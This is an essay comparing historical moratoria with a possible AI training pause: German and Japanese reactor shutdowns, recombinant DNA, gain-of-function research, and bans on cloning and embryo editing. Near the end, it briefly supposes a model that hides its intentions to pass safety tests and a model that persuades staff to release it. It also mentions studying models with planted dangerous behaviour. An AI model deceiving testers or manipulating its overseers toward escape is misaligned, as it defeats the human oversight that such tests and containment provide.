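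Germany's closures ran to schedule until Russia invaded Ukraine and gas became scarce. The governing coalition argued for months about the last three reactors, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2. It then let them run for another three and a half months without new fuel, and they closed on 15 April 2023. *It is official* (Kędzierski, 2023) describes this extension as the only change the government made to the phase-out in response to the energy crisis.

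### Whether the moratorium caused the phase-out

Barnett cites Germany as a country that extended a short halt until it became permanent. That describes the eight oldest reactors fairly well. For the rest of the fleet, the 2011 law largely restored the 2002 law, including its original electricity allowances. Clean Energy Wire, a news service that covers German energy policy, points out that the last plant would have closed in 2022 under those allowances. Germany would probably have left nuclear power at about the same time if Merkel had never extended the reactors' operating lives and the accident had never happened.

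Opposition to nuclear power also long predated the moratorium. The Greens had campaigned against it since their founding in 1980. In a poll the Guardian reported in August 2010, 56% of Germans opposed longer lifetimes for reactors. ParlamentníListy.cz's *Německá chyba, kterou nelze opravit?* repeats the figure. Less than two weeks into the moratorium, voters in Baden-Württemberg ended almost six decades of conservative rule and gave Germany its first Green state premier.

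This older opposition is only part of the explanation, because it had not prevented the extension. BASE concedes in *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* that the 2002 decision did not rest on a lasting political consensus. Without the accident, the extension might well have stood until the Greens or Social Democrats returned to office. The accident changed the conservatives' position. The three-month moratorium then made it easier to close the oldest reactors, because they were already off when it ended and a nervous government would have had to take responsibility for restarting them.

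The moratorium had an end date, but the government told experts to review the plants without saying what result would allow the idle ones to restart. After the law had passed, Germany reported on its plants for a Europe-wide stress test and found them highly robust against external events and failures of safety systems, according to BASE's *After Fukushima*. The report also recommended some improvements in emergency planning. These findings could not save the reactors, because the ethics commission had considered whether the country could do without nuclear power, and a good safety record has little bearing on that.

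Germany is therefore a poor example of a government drifting into a ban few people had wanted. It better illustrates Barnett's other fear, that people with lasting objections to a technology will take over a halt others meant to be brief.

### Dismantling the plants

Friedrich Merz, Germany's conservative chancellor, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, according to Digi24's *Friedrich Merz*. But in March he called it "irreversible", according to El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear* (2026). His coalition agreement with the Social Democrats confirms the exit. ERR's *Merz* explains that he would need a majority in the Bundestag to undo it. The Social Democrats refuse to support a reversal, so he would need votes from the far-right AfD, and he has ruled out working with that party.

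Meanwhile, the plants are being dismantled. The owners of the last three received dismantling permits between April 2023 and September 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026). Bavaria issued the permit for Isar 2 although its environment minister thought closing the plant had been wrong. He explained in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Glauber* (2024) that federal law obliged his ministry to issue it.

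Each stage of dismantling makes Isar 2 harder to restart. The operator, PreussenElektra, first removed the fuel from the reactor. In 2024 it flushed radioactive deposits out of the systems to prepare them for removal. By October 2026 workers were cutting up the parts inside the reactor vessel, and PreussenElektra had just received its last permit, which covers the vessel itself. It expects to finish in 2040. The workers' average age is 50, and the company is building a battery store beside the plant and considering a data centre or a fusion project for the site, according to Antenne Bayern's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage*.

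In June 2026 former managers of German nuclear plants wrote to Merz that the recently closed reactors could still run again, and asked him to suspend dismantling and change the law (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group and a German pro-nuclear association, which concluded that owners could modernise up to 14 reactors. It estimated that their electricity would cost €37 per megawatt-hour, against a wholesale price of about €90, and that the first reactors would be back in 2031.

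These figures come from campaigners for nuclear power, and no owner has offered to test them. The managers themselves wrote that the present owners have no interest in restarting their plants, though they thought other investors would if the law allowed it. The study also assumed that dismantling would stop in January 2027. It named Isar 2 among the first candidates for a restart, four months before PreussenElektra received permission to remove the reactor vessel. Calls for a return still continue. In November a council of experts at the think tank R21 recommended a larger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026).

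Germany could still return to nuclear power by changing the law and building new reactors. But every part that workers remove from the old reactors makes a return more expensive and gives the owner more reason to plan for something else. A future majority in favour of nuclear power would have to spend much more than Merkel would have in June 2011, when she could have had the seven suspended reactors switched back on.

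### How Japan's reactors came to stand idle

Japan's reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident, although the country never passed a law against running them. Each reactor must stop for inspection after about 13 months of operation. By custom, and under agreements with local authorities, a utility then seeks the consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town before a contentious restart. After the accident, governors withheld their consent and the national government added stress tests, so reactors stopped one by one as their inspections came due and stayed off. In May 2011 the prime minister also asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant, which stands in an earthquake zone, to close it temporarily. The company agreed, although he had no legal power to insist.

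Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and the last one still running stopped on 5 May 2012. Two at the Ohi plant ran again from that July until September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015. Japan's reactors produced 84.2% of their full-capacity output in fiscal 1998, their best year, and nothing in fiscal 2014, according to Japan Today's *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity*.

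Japan's shutdown was a de facto ban that parliament had neither debated nor enacted. There was therefore no law to repeal, and each reactor had to qualify for restart separately.

### What a restart required

In September 2012 Japan set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Its predecessor had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In July 2013 the new body published safety standards that applied to existing reactors as well as future ones. Utilities had to recalculate the worst earthquake and tsunami each plant might face and strengthen the plant accordingly. Each plant also needed backup power and cooling that would survive the loss of the main systems, and protection against fires and terrorist attacks. No important building could stand above an active fault.

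These standards gave Japanese utilities conditions they could work towards to restart each reactor, which German utilities never had. But the utility had to prove that its reactor met the standards, and this could be hard. In 2024 the regulator rejected a reactor for the first time, Tsuruga 2, because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. Barnett fears that AI developers would face a similar burden of proof, but in Japan most of the requirements concerned things that engineers could build or measure, so the regulator could approve many other reactors.

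A reactor that passed the regulator's review still needed local consent. The regulator approved the design of reactor 6 at Tokyo utility Tepco's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2017, but the governor of Niigata did not agree to a restart until November 2025. Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* reports that, before the governor agreed, the national government promised to pay for all the evacuation routes and extended its financial support from communities within 10 kilometres of a nuclear plant to those within 30. Tepco offered ¥100 billion to help create businesses and jobs. Tepco and the government could bargain with the official whose consent they needed, which no utility can do under California's waste condition. The reactor restarted on 21 January 2026, after 13 years and 10 months.

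Courts could stop a reactor even after the regulator and the governor had approved it. In March 2016, after residents of the neighbouring prefecture sued, a court in Otsu ordered a reactor at the Takahama plant to stop weeks after it had restarted. In 2017 the Hiroshima High Court barred the Ikata 3 reactor from running because of a volcano about 130 kilometres away. Later rulings lifted both orders, each within thirteen months. Injunctions made restarts less predictable but did not keep the fleet closed.

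By late 2026 utilities had restarted 15 of Japan's 33 operable reactors. They had retired the other 21 of the original 54, including all six at Fukushima Daiichi, so the halt was permanent for many reactors in Japan too. The 33 operable reactors produced 33.6% of their possible output in fiscal 2025. No other restart is due before April 2027, and work on a sea wall will probably delay the next reactor, Tomari 3, until summer 2027 or later. In September 2026 the owner of Hamaoka withdrew its application to restart two reactors after falsifying earthquake data, as *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* reports.

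### Why one halt ended and the other did not

Japanese utilities kept many of their idle reactors in working order and spent heavily to meet the new standards. In 2023 parliament excluded years lost to safety reviews or court orders from the limit on a reactor's operating life. German utilities had no reason to spend money on reactors that the law forbade them to run.

The halt was also more expensive for Japan, which imports nearly all its fuel and has no power lines to other countries. The economy ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power added ¥3.6 trillion to fuel costs in fiscal 2013, though high oil prices and a weak yen accounted for part of that. Tepco still charges at least 10% more than two utilities that restarted more of their reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). Germany had its own coal, a growing supply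 of wind and solar power, and neighbours to trade electricity with. Even the gas crisis of 2022 kept its last reactors running only a few months longer, so high energy prices do not end a halt by themselves.

Opponents of nuclear power had more influence over national policy in Germany than in Japan. The Greens helped to write the nuclear phase-out into German law in 2002 and were in government again when the last plants closed. In Japan, there were very large protests in 2012, and the government planned to give up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. That December it lost an election to the Liberal Democratic Party, which favours nuclear power and has led every government since. Opponents could still delay individual reactors through governors and courts. In February 2025 the cabinet dropped its long-standing aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power, and it now wants reactors to supply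 about 20% of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10%.

These two cases show that an end date does not guarantee that a halt will end, and that a halt without one can still be lifted. They cannot show which differences between the countries mattered most, because Japan had costlier fuel, a written standard, intact plants and a government more supportive of nuclear power. Some of the differences also result from others. Germany dismantled its reactors because it had already decided not to use them again, so dismantling helps to explain why the exit is hard to reverse but not why Germany chose it. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often governments extend a short moratorium. Japan's halt is ending, but it kept most of the fleet idle for longer than the ten years in Barnett's definition.

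Germany and Japan shut down reactors that were already running, whereas most proposals for an AI pause would leave existing models in use and forbid larger ones. Data centres would stay open and many engineers would keep their jobs, so such a pause would be closer to Japan's idle but maintained reactors than to Germany's Isar 2. A rule that made companies delete their models or break up their computing clusters would be closer to the German case.

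## Pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Advocates of an AI pause can point to two halts in biology that ended. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and seven months later the field agreed on how to resume. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in December 2017. Both fit Barnett's class of moratoria that authorities soon lifted. But in May 2025 the government halted a much wider range of such research, and that halt was still in force in late November 2026.

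### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides. In the early 1970s the usual host was *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to give it genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, and he postponed the experiment.

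In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, while the rest of molecular biology could continue. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The halt had no end date, but was to last only until scientists had assessed the hazards better or had found ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to appoint a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. The NIH appointed the committee that October. The letter had no legal force, but biologists seem to have complied.

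About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that most of the postponed work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, which they graded as minimal, low, moderate or high. Some precautions were physical, such as filtered air and restricted entry. For riskier experiments, researchers would also have to use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Nobody had bred suitable bacteria yet, so part of the work still had to wait. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

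The NIH turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1, an ordinary bench with careful habits, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks. They also sorted host bacteria into three grades. In the middle grade, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. DNA from mammals needed stricter containment than DNA from simpler animals because it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. Laboratories with NIH funding had to comply or risk losing it, but the guidelines did not bind companies.

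Some local politicians wanted more than this. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for three months, then extended the halt for another three. A board of local residents spent months hearing evidence and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. Extending a pause therefore does not always lead to a ban, although it did for Germany's oldest reactors.

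Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to put the rules into law and extend them to industry. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission to take charge. None passed, partly because scientists lobbied hard against them and partly because the research began to look safer while Congress was debating it. The bills' failure made it much easier to loosen the rules later, because the NIH could revise its own guidelines whenever its committee and director agreed, without waiting for Congress.

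### The evidence that loosened the rules

Much of the reassurance came from studies of K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. It had spent more than fifty years in culture, and when volunteers swallowed it, it disappeared from their guts within days. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that foreign genes were very unlikely to make K-12 cause an epidemic. The same year, biologists discovered that stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria can't edit these out, so they would seldom make a working animal protein by accident.

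Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH led a direct test. Their team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Polyoma was a good worst case because it infects mice very easily, researchers can detect even a slight infection, and it does not harm people. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA infected mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself.

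The historian Susan Wright has argued that politics also shaped the new consensus. In her account, scientists who wanted to prevent legislation focused on the risk of an epidemic and paid too little attention to other hazards, such as those to laboratory workers. Scientists did have an interest in reassuring Congress, but they also had results that their critics could examine, and in the decades since, nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant bacteria.

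The NIH relaxed its guidelines in several steps from 1978, and by 1982 most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. That year human insulin made by bacteria went on sale. The earlier, stricter rules had hindered some research, though. In 1978 a Harvard team working on the insulin gene had to take its experiment to a British government laboratory at Porton Down to find a P4 suite.

The guidelines still exist, though in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that would cover all biohazards but remove red tape for low-risk work. The rules that ended the pause have lasted far longer than the pause did. For most of that time, NIH dropped requirements as the evidence improved, so the rules did not act as a regulatory ratchet.

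### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed kind makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011 news spread that teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

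On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories that year, the US government stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It also asked researchers already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects. An agency could exempt work that it judged urgently necessary for public health or national security, and the NIH eventually let 10 of the 21 go ahead.

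The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, was to recommend one. Consultants analyzed the risks and benefits, but they had too little data on laboratory accidents to say how likely a pandemic was, so they mostly compared one virus with another. The board reported in May 2016. On 19 December 2017 the health department published its framework, under which a panel of officials would review any proposed research likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The NIH lifted the pause the same day.

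This release condition was much easier to meet than California's condition on nuclear waste, because the government that imposed the halt could also write the policy that ended it. Officials only had to agree on how to decide which experiments to fund, and nobody had to prove that the experiments were safe. Even that took more than three years, and scientists still disagreed about the danger when it was done.

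### The halt of 2025

The Covid pandemic revived the dispute because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm* (2026), recalls that concern rose sharply but little changed in the United States at first. The Biden administration issued a stricter policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), described existing oversight as insufficient and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a replacement policy was in place. It gave the White House science office 120 days to produce one.

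The NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research on 7 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June it told grant holders to search their projects for such work by the end of the month and said it would accept no requests for exceptions. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, reported that the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and had flagged another 172. The 2014 pause had covered only three groups of viruses.

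The list was longer partly because senior officials overruled the staff who had tried to shorten it. According to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the agency's infectious disease institute identified projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they did not consider dangerous. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, made them submit the full list for a temporary pause. That summer the American Society for Microbiology led a letter protesting that much of the suspended work was essential to public health and already faced close review.

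The replacement policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work with any biological agent falls under the ban if it could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, which include making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to useful treatments. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

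Work that might produce one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research and can still receive funding. The researcher and a committee at their institution must assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding dangerous work. An independent board then advises the funding agency on whether the project stays outside the ban, and should normally decide within 90 days. The researcher therefore has to show that an experiment will not become dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the 2017 framework, a researcher could also argue that a dangerous experiment was worth doing with enough precautions. Under the U.S. Government policy, the new plan cannot be used to permit such work.

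The suspension should end when the funding agencies have issued their own guidance and the board exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then allows the flagged projects to go to review. One section of the policy sets a 120-day deadline for the guidance (17 November 2026), and another sets a 180-day deadline (16 January 2027). In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the flagged research as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

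The replacement rules will therefore let some projects resume and bar others indefinitely. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the policy does not expire if nobody renews it. Much will depend on how reviewers interpret the definition. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Wain-Hobson, who calls the policy excellent, challenges its critics to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function work helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or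 vaccine.

Researchers can still do some of the work. The ban applies only to federal funding, and the policy states that stopping privately funded research would require new legislation. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, also remains eligible for federal funding unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. These exceptions may make the ban easier to tolerate, but they are little help to a university laboratory that depends on NIH funding.

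### Whether an AI pause would end the same way

The 1974 halt was easy to start and lift partly because the field was small. Berg and his co-signatories included leaders of the new research, and most laboratories depended on a few public funders. The signatories wanted to get back to work and shaped the terms for resuming, so groups with other aims had little chance to take control of the halt.

Frontier AI is a small field in the sense that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But those companies compete for customers and investment, and most of the researchers who signed the 2023 letter did not control them. A government would probably have to impose any lasting AI pause, as happened with gain-of-function research in 2014 and 2025, and researchers could not then end it themselves.

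A named body assigned to write replacement rules would be easier to copy. Manheim's proposed panel of safety experts could do for AI what the NIH's committee did for recombinant DNA. It would also partly answer Barnett's argument about proof, because regulators can agree on how to manage a risk before anyone has shown it to be negligible. But the science office missed its 120-day deadline, and its policy kept much of the halt in place. For AI, the replacement rules would probably be a licensing regime, and a strict one could become the de facto ban that Barnett feared.

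No large group gained from keeping recombinant DNA research halted. Some environmentalists and residents opposed the work, but the first biotechnology companies and their investors wanted it to proceed. Gain-of-function research had less support because it has few paying customers, and after Covid it had determined opponents with allies in government. An AI pause would face stronger pressure from both sides, including investors who wanted it lifted and workers who wanted it kept because they feared for their jobs.

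Measuring the risk would be harder for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. Rowe and Martin could feed bacteria to mice and see whether the mice fell ill. Nobody could run a similar experiment to test whether an enhanced flu virus would cause a pandemic, so the 2017 decision rested largely on judgement, and a later government disagreed with it. Testers can measure many abilities of an AI model, such as whether it can break into a computer network, but a model that hid its intentions, as in Barnett's argument, could pass their tests.

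A pause on training might also stop the experiments needed to lift it. If some dangerous abilities appear only in models above the compute limit, researchers who are allowed to study only smaller models cannot learn how to control those abilities. The recombinant DNA pause created a similar problem. The polyoma experiment joined an animal virus's DNA to bacterial DNA, which was one of the two things the 1974 letter had asked biologists not to do. The NIH solved the problem by allowing the experiment in a P4 laboratory.

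An AI pause could have a similar exemption, allowing one isolated and closely supervised site to train a model above the limit solely for study. The comparison is imperfect because polyoma was harmless to people, and a model, unlike bacteria, might try to persuade the staff to release it. The site would also hold the most capable model in the world, giving every company and government without access a reason to demand its own exemption. Researchers could instead study small models in which they had planted dangerous behaviour, but regulators would then have to judge how well the results applied to large ones.

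## Bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing

Barnett counted the bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing among the moratoria that became indefinite. Many countries outlawed cloning babies around 2000, and none seems to have allowed it since. About 70 countries forbid heritable editing by law (Hunt, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, 2026), and no country has a law that explicitly permits it (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing*, 2026).

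To clone an animal, researchers take the nucleus out of an egg, replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy, and prompt the egg to divide. In reproductive cloning, they transfer the embryo to a womb, and the offspring has almost the same DNA as the original animal. In therapeutic cloning, they instead take stem cells from the embryo after a few days for research or treatment.

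Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of a sperm, egg or embryo that doctors use to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on to later generations. Ordinary gene therapy alters other cells in a patient's body, such as blood stem cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only live birth from 277 attempts. President Clinton soon barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to refrain from it. That June his bioethics commission advised Congress to ban the use of cloning to create a child, with a clause that would require a review after three to five years.

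Congress never passed a law against human cloning. Nearly all its members opposed cloning to produce babies, but they could not agree on whether to ban therapeutic cloning as well. California adopted a five-year moratorium in 1997, and in 2002, shortly before it ran out, legislators replaced it with a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. Two European bans were written without an end date. A 1998 protocol to a human rights treaty forbade the cloning of human beings, and a 2001 British law made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman.

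The dispute over therapeutic cloning also prevented a global treaty. In November 2003, the legal committee of the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone work on a convention for two years, according to a UN press release. Negotiators later settled for a declaration that asked states to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life.

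The UN General Assembly adopted its declaration on human cloning in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005). The declaration is not binding, and governments could disagree about which forms of cloning it covered because of the word "inasmuch". The British ambassador called it "ambiguous", according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, and Britain continued to license therapeutic cloning.

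### A ban that expires every year

No US statute makes heritable editing a crime. The country relies instead on a rider, a provision attached to a larger bill, in the annual law that funds the FDA. The rider first appeared in a House spending bill in June 2015, soon after Chinese researchers reported the first edits to human embryos. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the same bill required the FDA to set up a committee, including religious experts, to review a report on embryos with three genetic parents. President Obama signed the rider into law on 18 December 2015. *The FDA is prohibited from going germline* explains that it was due to lapse on 30 September 2016, but Congress has renewed it ever since.

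A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must first apply to the FDA, and it may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The fiscal 2026 version of the rider, in the US Congress' *H.R. 5371*, forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never start, and the developer has no way to win permission by submitting evidence. This is stricter than the regime Barnett feared, in which developers could at least submit evidence, though a regulator would probably reject it.

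The rider came closest to ending in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House and a subcommittee left it out of the draft budget. Two weeks later, on 4 June, the full committee restored it by voice vote. Robert Aderholt, the Republican who first introduced it, told colleagues that embryo editing still had "too many unknowns", Scientific American reported. Nita Lowey, the Democrat who chaired the committee, complained that the rider in effect denied every case regardless of its merits. But she accepted it, as did Sanford Bishop, the subcommittee chairman who had removed it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Bishop had come to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted. More than seven years later, Congress has not replaced it with a permanent policy.

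In June 2026 the House passed a fiscal 2027 budget that again includes the rider (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). The Senate had not passed its own version by late November, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

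Despite this sunset clause, Congress seldom votes on the ban itself, because the rider is part of the bill that funds the FDA each year. Anyone who wants to remove it must start a dispute over designer babies during a budget negotiation, for the benefit of very few voters. Since 1996, Congress has in the same way kept an older rider that bars federal funding for research that destroys human embryos.

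### The edited twins and the calls for a fixed term

Scientists were less opposed to heritable editing in principle than these laws suggest. In February 2017 a panel of the US National Academies concluded that such editing might one day be permissible, under tight restrictions and only to prevent serious disease. Its co-chair, Alta Charo, said in KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) that the technique was not ready yet but "might be safe enough to try in the future".

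In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen place. Scientists around the world condemned him. Nobody has shown that the edits protect the girls, and safer ways to avoid HIV already existed. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

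The births also led to the first prominent proposal for a halt with an end date. In March 2019, specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reported. They included Paul Berg, who had organised the recombinant DNA letter 45 years earlier. They proposed that no country allow gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years, rather than a permanent ban. After that, each country could decide for itself if it gave public notice, consulted others and had broad support at home. Governments never adopted the plan.

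A five-year moratorium starting in 2019 would have ended in 2024. In May 2025 three societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. They argued that nobody could yet make heritable editing safe, that there was no compelling medical need for it and that society had not reached an ethical consensus. Bruce Levine, a past president of one of the societies, said in Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) that scientists would lack the tools "for at least the next 10 years". The call has no legal force. Many of the societies' members develop gene therapies for living patients, so they would lose little from a ban and could lose a great deal if the birth of a child harmed by editing turned the public against genetic medicine.

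The societies also wanted to restrict access to the equipment, materials and regulatory approvals needed for heritable editing. That may deter another He Jiankui, but it could also slow research into whether editing is safe. By November 2025 they were reaffirming their position against companies that wanted to normalise the practice, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

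The proposed end date has already begun to slip from 2035. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years", which runs to 2036. They also wanted the moratorium to last until strong legal and ethical frameworks exist. The ten years have become a minimum, and lifting the moratorium would also depend on worldwide agreement.

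Meanwhile, embryo editing is improving. Hunt, reporting for CNN in July 2026, described two studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, on early human embryos. Earlier experiments with CRISPR-Cas9 had sometimes caused embryos to lose a whole chromosome. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist who was not involved in the studies, said she had thought embryo editing "a non-starter" six years earlier but now considered treatment possible in the future.

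Governments have not followed. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, but withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to permit the practice.

### Britain's exception for mitochondrial donation

Britain has made a narrow exception to its ban for mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have a little of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The child gets about 0.1% of its DNA from the donor, and a girl can pass that DNA on to her own children.

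British law forbids clinics to implant genetically altered embryos, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. Both houses approved the exception in February 2015, after several scientific reviews and a public consultation. A clinic needs a licence, and the fertility regulator must also approve each patient. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births. Because the exception named one technique and one group of diseases, Parliament did not have to decide whether heritable changes were acceptable in general, and editing nuclear DNA is still illegal.

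The American rider blocks mitochondrial donation too. SP Foundation's *Why Democrats reopened the debate about germline gene editing* (2019) reports that researchers hoped to use it for diseases that affect 1,000 to 4,000 American births a year. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen suggested that Congress treat it separately from other heritable changes so that the FDA could assess it, but Congress has not done so. Some families have gone abroad, and in 2016 a New York doctor announced a birth after carrying out part of the procedure in Mexico.

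### Disgust or weak demand

One explanation for why these bans have lasted so long is that moral disgust makes them permanent. The wording of the UN declaration supports this, because it objects to cloning on grounds of human dignity. If cloning is wrong for that reason, better safety data cannot make it acceptable, so the ban has no condition for repeal that scientists could meet. California's moratorium became permanent within five years, and American legislators restored the rider even though their committee chairs had doubts about it. *Germ line gene editing*, a law review article, argues that the 2015 rider cut short a national debate that had barely begun.

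A more mundane explanation is that few people need what the bans forbid. Michèle Ramsay, a geneticist at Wits University, told the South African meeting that two carriers of cystic fibrosis have a 75% chance, at each conception, of having a child without the disease. Doctors can test embryos and transfer an unaffected one, so editing would help only the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit a disorder. Cloning has even fewer uses. Infertile couples can use donors, and since 2007 scientists have been able to make versatile stem cells from adult human cells without an embryo.

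Heritable genome editing has also not been shown to be safe. Doctors can check a few cells of an edited embryo, but the other cells may carry a different edit or none, and examining them all would destroy the embryo. As with Barnett's deceptive AI models, the available tests cannot rule out the failure that regulators fear. Regulators could still approve it without being certain it is safe, as Britain's did for mitochondrial donation.

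Demand seems to matter more than disgust. Many people found in vitro fertilisation repugnant before the first birth in 1978, but infertile couples wanted it, the babies were healthy, and it became routine. Britain relaxed its rules for the families with the strongest medical reason to ask. The American experience with mitochondrial donation is evidence against this view, because the rider remains in place even though families want the treatment and another country licenses it. The reason looks more like inertia than disgust, since the families are few and their treatment falls under a ban aimed at something else. None of the bans has yet been tested by a safe technique that large numbers of people want, which would be the hardest test.

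### One precedent, two lessons

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, uses the cloning declaration in *The Feasibility of a Pause* to argue that such a halt is feasible. It says the declaration led many countries to ban human cloning, and it counts 60 countries with full or partial bans and no verified case of a cloned person. Barnett cites the same bans as a warning, because it is unclear whether anyone will ever lift them.

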